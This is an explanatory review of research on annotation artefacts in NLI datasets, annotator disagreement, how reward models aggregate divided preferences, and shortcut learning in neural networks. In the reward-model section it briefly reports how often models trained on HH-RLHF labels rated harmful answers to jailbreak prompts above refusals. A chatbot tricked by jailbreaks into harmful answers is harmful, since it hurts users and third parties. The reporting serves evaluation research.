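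To test whether a model relied only on the hypothesis, researchers chose SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. Changing the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

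RoBERTa gave the new correct answer for 76% to 90% of items in five of the six possible label changes. In the sixth, from neutral to entailment, its accuracy was only 42%, although the paper's text describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. Each change had only 50 items, but the low score would be expected if RoBERTa had learned that added details signal "neutral". The other results show that it often used the premise even when the hypothesis contained a cue.

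In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran such tests without rewriting sentences by hand. They took pairs that a model had classified as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The two sentences were then almost certainly unrelated, so the model's answer should have changed to "neutral". They checked 50 of these new pairs from MultiNLI by hand, and the old answer was wrong for all of them.

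Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time, while those trained on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker cues, changed it at least 97% of the time. But strong cues did not always make models inattentive. Part of the input in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, was also highly predictive on its own, yet models changed their answers about 98% of the time or more.

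Examples in a prompt could have a similar effect to training. With no examples from MultiNLI in its prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer 92.9% of the time. With one example of each label, it changed its answer 66.0% of the time, even though its ordinary accuracy improved with more examples. The test also misses some shortcuts. For example, a model that only looks for shared words would pass, because two random sentences share few words.

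More direct evidence comes from removing a suspected cue while keeping the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model propose cues, and kept ten that were statistically associated with labels in MultiNLI. Another language model then rewrote sentences to remove each cue, and a third checked that the correct label had not changed. A manual check of 100 accepted rewrites found the correct label unchanged in 94.

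A classifier counted as using a cue if removing that cue made the associated label less likely. BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa used six. Neither used one of the strongest, "always" or "every" in the premise combined with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. The rewrites often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect of any single cue may be too large.

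The newest evidence on large language models comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They deleted every noun from NLI items and measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a three-label task, R, the share of its above-chance accuracy that it keeps, is about 65%. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to produce examples that existing models got wrong.

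The models might have memorised MultiNLI, so the researchers also built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MultiNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models tested kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items written to avoid cues (37% to 57%). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "no", the order reversed in all seven models tested.

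The two styles also differed in other ways, such as length, and most items had only one human check, but the reversal is hard to explain without cues. However, the models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free items when the sentences were intact, so they did not need cues to get the right answer. The experiment shows that current models can fall back on cues when a sentence is damaged, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle normal sentences.

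### Datasets written by language models

Replacing crowd workers with language models can make artefacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs. Proebsting and Poliak then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with, in a sample of 300 | Accuracy of hypothesis-only BERT |
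|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |

GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the crowd workers', but they were also the easiest to guess without the premise. Checking the labels would not have revealed this problem. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote.

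The language models also produced some of the same cues as the human workers. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's data, higher than on SNLI. Several of the words that predicted labels came from the instructions, including "couch" for Mistral's contradictions and "catch" for Llama's neutral sentences. This fits the theory that the two-dogs example primed human workers, though language models may copy from a prompt more readily than people do.

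Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the generated sentences, and more careful methods may leave fewer cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, tested two language models on the hypotheses alone. Their F1 scores were 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. However, a classifier trained on the dataset would be a stricter test, because a model that has not trained on it has had no chance to learn its writers' habits.

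### Removing the cues

Gururangan and colleagues give two reasons for caution about deleting the easy examples. Deletion can create new artefacts. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mainly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a cue for those labels. Models can also learn useful facts from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. Artefacts come from having too many examples of one kind in the dataset, not from errors in individual examples, so they suggest balancing the cues across labels.

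Elazar and colleagues did something similar by adding pairs with random premises to MultiNLI's training data and labelling them "neutral". The same hypothesis then appeared with different labels, depending on the premise. The model T5-large changed its answer in 71.5% of their premise swaps before this training and 99.7% after it. Its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%. But the added examples closely resembled the premise-swap test, so the result does not show that other shortcuts disappeared.

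Another approach keeps the data but gives less weight to examples that a biased model answers confidently. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) first trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, then weighted each training example by roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is that model's confidence in its answer. Before rescaling, an example with a confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.2, and one with a confidence of 0.4 gets 4.0.

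The main model's accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and its agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. This improvement is small, and it is hard to interpret because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew also reports two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. The higher one cannot be correct for the same test set, since models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% would have to agree on at least 46.8% of items, more than the reported 45.0%.

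Ravuru and Srivastava had more success by targeting the cues they had found. During training, they combined the main classifier with a simple model that saw only those cues, so the main classifier gained less from learning them. They also reweighted the examples to balance the cues across labels. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, but RoBERTa's rose by only 4.1 points. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

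They also studied the Civil Comments toxicity data, where identity words can act as cues. They grouped the comments by label and by the identity mentioned, and measured BERT's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Retraining BERT's final layer on balanced data raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. BERT was still 19 points less accurate on the worst group than overall.

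Developers can also state the intended rule in words, but adding it to the training examples may not be enough. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on two language models fine-tuned on small samples of toxicity data about gender. Putting a description of the intended rule before each example did not improve their average F1 scores. The researchers then added a misleading rule and trained the models to predict the right label when given the intended rule but not when given the misleading one. This raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.71 to 0.82 for Qwen 2.5 7B, even though neither model saw a rule during testing.

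## What a model learns when annotators disagree

Five workers labelled each test item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the researchers kept the majority answer as the one correct label. Many of these votes were split. Annotators can disagree for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

An annotator may slip, by misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. More votes will outweigh her mistake.

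Annotators may disagree because the item is ambiguous. In one SNLI pair, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 people to label this pair in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Fifty chose entailment and 50 chose neutral, so collecting more labels did not produce a majority.

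Annotators may read the instructions differently. In another SNLI pair, a black race car starts up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same scene, as all five annotators assumed. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that people typically disagree more when they cannot safely make this assumption. Clearer instructions would help here.

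Finally, annotators may have different values or experience. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Twitter posts by vulnerable people in Chicago. Student annotators saw less aggression in the posts than community members, who flagged more of them because they wanted to protect their neighbours. Whoever writes the instructions could remove this difference only by choosing one group's view over the other's.

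### Disagreement that more votes do not settle

If disagreement is only noise, people's answers should scatter around one right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets. They showed each pair to 50 people, who rated it on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and correcting for differences in how people used the slider, they were left with 496 pairs, averaging 39 ratings each.

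Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then fitted two kinds of curve to each pair's ratings. One was a single bell curve, which could be wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. The other could have several peaks, to fit raters who fell into camps. They checked which curve better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, one peak was enough. Where the two curves differed, the one with several peaks nearly always predicted better, so the camps reappeared among new raters. Disagreement also persisted when raters saw more context.

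Nie and colleagues collected far more labels per item for their dataset, ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items come from SNLI and MultiNLI, and the researchers chose only those on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. The rest come from αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

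Carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement in ChaosNLI. Workers had to pass an entry test of five easy items, and about 40% of those who tried the SNLI and MultiNLI task failed it. The researchers also mixed easy items into the real work and blocked people who often got them wrong.

With 100 votes, annotators largely agreed on some items that had seemed disputed. Three of the five original annotators had said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral". The majority label changed for 25% of the chosen SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI ones. Other items, like the one with the parachute, stayed close to an even split. The original votes had looked much the same in both cases, because five votes are too few to distinguish chance from real disagreement.

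Nie and colleagues tested six families of language models on these items, including BERT and RoBERTa. The models were about 90% accurate on the items with the most agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least, where most did little better than always guessing the most common label. Some of this failure was unavoidable, because when only 51 of 100 people choose a label, which answer counts as "correct" is largely a matter of chance.

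But people could predict most of the majority labels. When a fresh panel of 100 annotators judged a sample of the items, its majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MultiNLI items. The best model's accuracy on the full sets was 79% for SNLI and 64% for MultiNLI.

### Whether models can predict the split

A model trained with cross-entropy on individual votes should ideally give each label a probability equal to the share of votes it would receive. Nie and colleagues instead tested models trained on one label per example. They compared the models' probabilities with the human vote shares, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. The vote shares of two panels of 100 people were about 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 apart on MultiNLI. The closest model was 0.22 from the human shares on SNLI and 0.31 on MultiNLI, where giving every label a probability of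 one third would give a distance of 0.30. Larger models were more accurate on MultiNLI than smaller ones of the same family, but no closer to the human shares.

Newer models can reason in writing before they answer, which might help them notice other readings. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models from 2025 on ChaosNLI, recording each model's probabilities before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human shares in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, but it reduced the gap by only 8% to 15% on average.

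The researchers also gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On MultiNLI, the reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, so it almost completely determined which answers ranked highest. It explained only 9% of the variation in distance from the shares of annotators who chose each label, while the choice of model explained 83%. This is probably because written reasoning usually ends with a conclusion and rarely includes an estimate of how many people would reject it.

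Other recent evidence suggests that models predict the most popular answer better than they predict how annotators split. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds this for emotion labels, and cites work by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally struggled to predict disagreement across several tasks.

Models give some indication of which questions divide people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on which annotators agreed less. The most common disagreement between a model and an annotator was that the annotator took a side and the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say". In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a language model's binary judgements of chatbot replies were 93% accurate when all five human annotators agreed, and 75.5% accurate when the most common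 answer fell short of a majority. This drop is similar to the one Nie and colleagues found, but smaller.

Predicting a group's overall opinion is easier. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies common conditions under which language models do this better than human annotators, even annotators who belong to the group. A model can draw on many people's opinions, while each annotator supplies only one. But a good estimate of the group's average doesn't show how much its members differ.

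### Three ways to train on a split vote

Developers who have several labels per example can use them in three main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label for each example | The chance that each label would win the vote | Dissenting labels and the size of the majority |
| Soft labels | The share of annotators who chose each label | A predicted share for each label | Who gave which label, and so whether the same people always dissent |
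| Annotator-specific model | Each label, with the identity of its annotator | A separate prediction for each annotator | Little in training, but combining the predictions into one answer can lose the dissent again |

Majority voting makes opinion look more united than it is. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful. With five annotators per post, "hateful" wins 68% of the time, and with 101 annotators it wins about 98% of the time. A model trained on the winning labels should learn these percentages instead of the original 60%, so adding annotators per post makes it more confident even though opinion has not changed.

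Soft labels avoid this problem, as does training on every vote as a separate example. With only three annotators, however, a label's share of the votes on one post can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the model has to learn finer differences from the votes on similar posts.

An annotator-specific model needs many labels from each person. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who had labelled sentence pairs and explained their choices. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The annotators therefore had stable habits, but single answers mostly reflected the sentences they were labelling. Language models fine-tuned on one annotator's past work also imitated that person better than models that only saw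 examples or a description in the prompt.

### What majority voting removed from a hate speech dataset

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared all three methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, so a majority vote discards at least 16% of the individual training labels.

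The researchers trained three versions of BERT. The annotator-specific version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get one prediction.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
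| Annotator-specific | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that neither alternative fixes the problems caused by majority voting, and that developers should change how they collect labels. They suggest replacing the distinction between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm.

Their accuracy figures are weak evidence for this conclusion, because they measure every model against one label per post. Suppose again that 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% offensive. Three annotators would cast two hateful votes and one offensive vote with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the reverse with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288. When they split two to one, the majority label is therefore "hateful" 60% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly could match the recorded majority on only 60% of such posts. If opinion on the disputed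 posts is often this evenly divided, all three models were near the highest accuracy they could reach.

The confidence figures are more informative. The majority-vote model's wrong answers on these disputes had much higher confidence scores, as one would expect if voting had removed the disagreement from the training labels. A moderator who uses the score to decide which posts to check would miss more of that model's mistakes.

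The paper also argues that the disagreement comes from different thresholds for hate. In 42.6% of disputed test posts, annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". But in the other 57.4%, at least one annotator called the post normal, so most disputes were at least partly about whether the post was harmful at all.

Better evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 58.2% of pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the overlap was about as large between annotators who disagreed as between those who agreed. This makes it less likely that those who disagreed had misread the posts, though two people would probably both highlight a slur whatever they thought of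 the post.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge several limits. With only three annotators per post, they cannot separate different thresholds from ordinary mistakes. They had no information about the annotators' backgrounds, and they tested only one dataset and one type of model. Averaging the 106 outputs may also have hidden minority views that the model had learned. Jury learning, an alternative method, lets developers choose how much weight each group of annotators gets, but it needs the background information that HateXplain lacks.

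### Splitting labelling error into four parts

Repeated judgements by the same people can help to separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model for this, based on methods that survey researchers use. A label depends on the true answer and on four sources of variation:

- **Instance difficulty:** some items are hard for everyone.
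- **Annotator bias:** some people are consistently stricter or less careful than others.
- **Situational noise:** the same person answers differently when tired or distracted.
- **Relational alignment:** some people interpret items in similar ways, and others do not.

The model allows two definitions of truth. Under a shared truth, item j has one right answer, μⱼ. Under individual truths, the right answer for annotator i is μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is her stable difference from the common interpretation. A label that differs from μⱼ is an error if truth is shared, but it may be exactly what the annotator meant if truths are individual.

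Chew and colleagues applied their model to VariErr, which contains 500 of the disputed MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI. Four annotators labelled the items and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. Part of this link is circular, because they had used the annotators' answers to decide which items were ambiguous. They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By that definition, the error rate varied greatly among the four annotators but almost not at all from item to item.

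A third analysis looked at who accepted whose labels. A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance, which suggests that annotators often accepted more than one label for the same item. Of the variation in acceptance that the analysis attributed to its four sources, the judge's strictness accounted for 49%, the item for 40%, particular pairings of author and judge for 10%, and the label's author for 1%.

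Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit these data better than one shared truth. Their own test supports this less clearly, because it requires authors and pairings to account for much more variation than items, and here they account for much less. The largest source of variation, the judge's strictness, might reflect a general reluctance to reject other people's work. The researchers caution that annotators can agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on overlapping words, rather than a perspective. They also studied only one task, with four people.

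Their practical advice doesn't depend on this case. If most of the variation in labels comes from the items, developers can reasonably use consensus labels and spend money on clearer items and instructions. If it comes from stable differences between people, they should keep the individual labels.

### How a reward model combines preferences

The same problem arises when reward models learn from people who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that fitting one Bradley–Terry score per response to everyone's choices ranks the responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here amounts to each response's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can assign any score to any response.

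The reason is visible in the equation for the best fit. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. At the lowest loss, and leaving out a small term that keeps the scores from growing too large, every response a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over all the rivals b. The left side is the number of rivals that the fitted scores predict a will beat on average, and the right side is the number that it really beats. The scores therefore have to match each response's average result, but not its result against any particular rival. Since σ rises with r(a), a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score.

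Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Sixty percent of annotators prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first, and it predicts that only 42% of annotators will prefer A to B. More data would not correct this, because these scores are already the best fit to unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include each response's comparison with itself in the average, counted as half a win, which changes the averages but not the order.

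### Fault or reasonable compromise?

There is a good case for B because no annotator ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. If every annotator's first choice is worth two points to them, their second one point and their last none, B averages 1.4 points and A averages 1.2. A company that gives everyone the same chatbot may well want responses that few people dislike.

But B wins only because C is on the list. Without C, the reward would favour A by 60 to 40, even though no annotator prefers C to B. In practice, the list contains whatever responses the developers happened to sample, so a batch of poor responses can change which of two good ones scores higher.

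The rule also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is well known for this weakness.

Comparisons don't record how much people care. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority avoids a small annoyance, but the minority loses information they badly need. If the company had asked customers how useful each response was and averaged the answers, the chatbot would have kept mentioning the grants.

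A better algorithm cannot fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, it is not always possible to tell which option has the highest average value to people. They also show that Borda count gets the order right if, roughly, people's departures from the average opinion follow the same pattern for every response, as random error would. The grants break this condition, because opinions about them vary far more than opinions about most other content. However, the researchers warn that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

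Choosing B is therefore defensible when the stakes are similar for everyone, but a bad choice when a minority has much more to lose. A more basic problem is that the developers may never have chosen this voting rule or known they were using one.

Giving annotators different instructions can have the same effect as using annotators who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The researchers tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label.

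The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range. This penalises responses that do well on one standard and badly on the other. The rate fell to 13.4%, but accuracy at predicting which of two responses people found more helpful also fell, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How often preferences diverge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement in two datasets of chatbot responses. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one annotator had a strong preference. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, 39% of pairs diverged. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five, 24% did.

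The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% of the samples, vague prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

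Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. An annotator with no real preference between a long answer and a short one would produce the same evidence as one who had a preference.

A reward model could show that people are divided by giving both responses similar scores. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this for any single pair, but the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not do it reliably. The researchers used the gap between two scores to detect strongly divided pairs, and measured how often a divided pair ranked as more divided than an undivided one, where guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of just the majority's. Models that predicted a distribution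 of scores did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65 with the researchers' own training methods.

Language models that grade chatbots have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. Picking a winner when people disagree can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy. The most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark included six vague ones to which some model had replied by asking for clarification. That reply lost in five of the six cases.

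Asking people to choose between responses also hides cases where they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants approve as many responses as they liked. Each of 107 prompts had three responses and three raters. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had approval from two or more raters. The researchers argue that a reward built around a single winner would discard the other approved responses.

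The 79% figure shows that participants were easy to satisfy, but it is not evidence that they judged from different cultural viewpoints. Participants approved 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, two or more responses would have reached the threshold for about 80% of prompts.

The raters' written reasons are more useful. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three raters approved a response that gave practical advice, and two also approved one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits. A reader could want either response or both.

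Chua and colleagues describe their study as a diagnosis, not a survey of Malaysia, and they did not train a reward model. A reward model would give the runner-up a lower score, perhaps only slightly lower, rather than delete it. How much the difference matters depends on how hard developers then train the chatbot to maximize its score.

### Noise or information?

Researchers have long treated disagreement as noise. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, so that reliable annotators count for more. Treating disagreement as noise suits tasks with a definite answer, and some evidence supports it even in language inference. A distribution with one peak was enough to describe the judgments on most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sentence pairs, and 100 votes nearly settled the question about the headphones. But averaging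 cannot remove an error that all the annotators share.

Munir and colleagues take the opposite view, that treating disagreement as noise erases the perspectives of people outside the majority. They also argue that the agreement in many datasets is partly artificial. Crowd workers risk losing their pay if they depart from the expected answer, so they learn to guess what the client wants. Even ChaosNLI, which set out to record disagreement, warned its workers that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them.

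If this account of the incentives is right, datasets understate how much people disagree. But some dissenting labels are mistakes rather than different perspectives, and training a model to reproduce mistakes doesn't make it fairer to anyone.

Who the annotators are also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares different pools of annotators and reports that they disagree a great deal about individual items, although this is hard to see in small leaderboards. A company that trains on the individual labels can't ignore such differences, though one that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better may be able to.

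The commissioner's intent sometimes determines whether to keep the minority's labels. Perspective API is meant to find comments that drive people away, and a comment that would drive away one reader in five arguably qualifies, even if most raters would mark it as harmless. The minority's answers are therefore part of what the commissioner asked for. A soft label of 0.2 preserves them, and each publisher can then decide how many readers it is willing to lose.

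## Why networks learn shortcuts

A model can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell cows from camels using 1,000 correctly labelled pictures. In 950 of them, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the pictures right, and a rule that uses the animal's shape gets 100%. On new pictures where the backgrounds are always swapped, the background rule scores 0% and the shape rule still scores 100%.

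A model that uses shape can bring its average cross-entropy loss close to zero, while a model that uses only the background can reduce it only to 0.20, by giving the matching animal a probability of 0.95. Yet networks often rely on backgrounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and that may label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep".

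A large network can also combine the two approaches by using the background for the 950 ordinary pictures and memorising the 50 exceptions. Its training loss is then close to zero, but it will still fail on new exceptions.

### Which rules fit the data

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four levels, each a subset of the one before. They illustrate the levels with a toy dataset in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

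| Level | Example of a rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Shapes in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule at all | "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fits the training set | Memorise every picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Also fits a random test set | Go by location | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended solution | Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

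A small network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training data, because the moons were smaller. The labels don't show that people had shape in mind. The network's design also matters. This one could use location because it had a separate connection for every pixel, whereas a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole picture, could not have done so.

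The cow pictures are harder to explain than the stars and moons. Location fits the stars and moons perfectly, so the data give no reason to reject it. With the cow pictures, a network may rely on the background rule even though 50 of the company's pictures contradict it.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature alone gives the right label, which is 0.95 for the background and 1 for shape. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature. Grass fills much of a picture and a colour detector can find it, whereas working out an animal's shape takes several steps.

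To vary the two properties separately, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example started as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, which tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The sign of the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The researchers set the shortcut's predictivity at 90% or lower by moving the two classes closer together on that feature. They then mixed both numbers into a list of 100 values, which was all the network received. At this step they changed availability in two ways:

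- **Amplification** multiplies a feature by a constant, so that it causes larger differences in the input.
- **Nesting** passes a feature through random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo before it can use the feature.

Some use of the shortcut is reasonable in these data because two imperfect features together can predict better than one. The researchers therefore measured each network's *shortcut bias*, which is its reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier. The bias runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as it should.

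When both features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. The bias was 0.53 in one case the paper illustrates, and adding layers increased it.

Linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, showed little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This happened with both ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, and Tanh units, which flatten large values.

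The paper's theory suggests a reason. It treats a very wide network as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. A linear network has only one pattern, so amplifying a feature can only make that pattern stronger or weaker. A ReLU network has two, and amplification changes their proportions. When two features are equally predictive, the change favours the more available one. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, assumes that examples of each class lie close together, and approximates the ReLU formula. The difference between the features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the paper's sensitivity measure, so the theory is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

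Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and made one shape larger than the other. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, networks also relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. When the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour, accuracy rose on pictures where the bird and background conflicted.

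### Equal test scores, different behaviour

When several rules fit the data about equally well, which one a network learns can depend on accidents of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but the models may behave differently in use.

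The paper uses an epidemic to illustrate the problem. In the first weeks, a high infection rate with a short illness can produce the same growth in cases as a lower rate with a longer illness. Both explanations fit the early data but predict very different peaks. The paper also compares 1,000 models that predict a trait from people's genes. Their test scores were similar, and the small differences only weakly predicted which models would do well on another population. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

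Developers can check for underspecification by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the copies agree on the ordinary test set but classify cows on beaches differently, the training data did not determine how the model should treat those images.

A different problem from underspecification arises when the rule with the best test score is the wrong one for the job. Suppose some of the animals in the company's pictures are half hidden. The background then helps identify them, so the model that scores best on similar pictures will use it. Choosing models by test score will favour this shortcut, whatever the random seed.

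### Why the shortcut comes first

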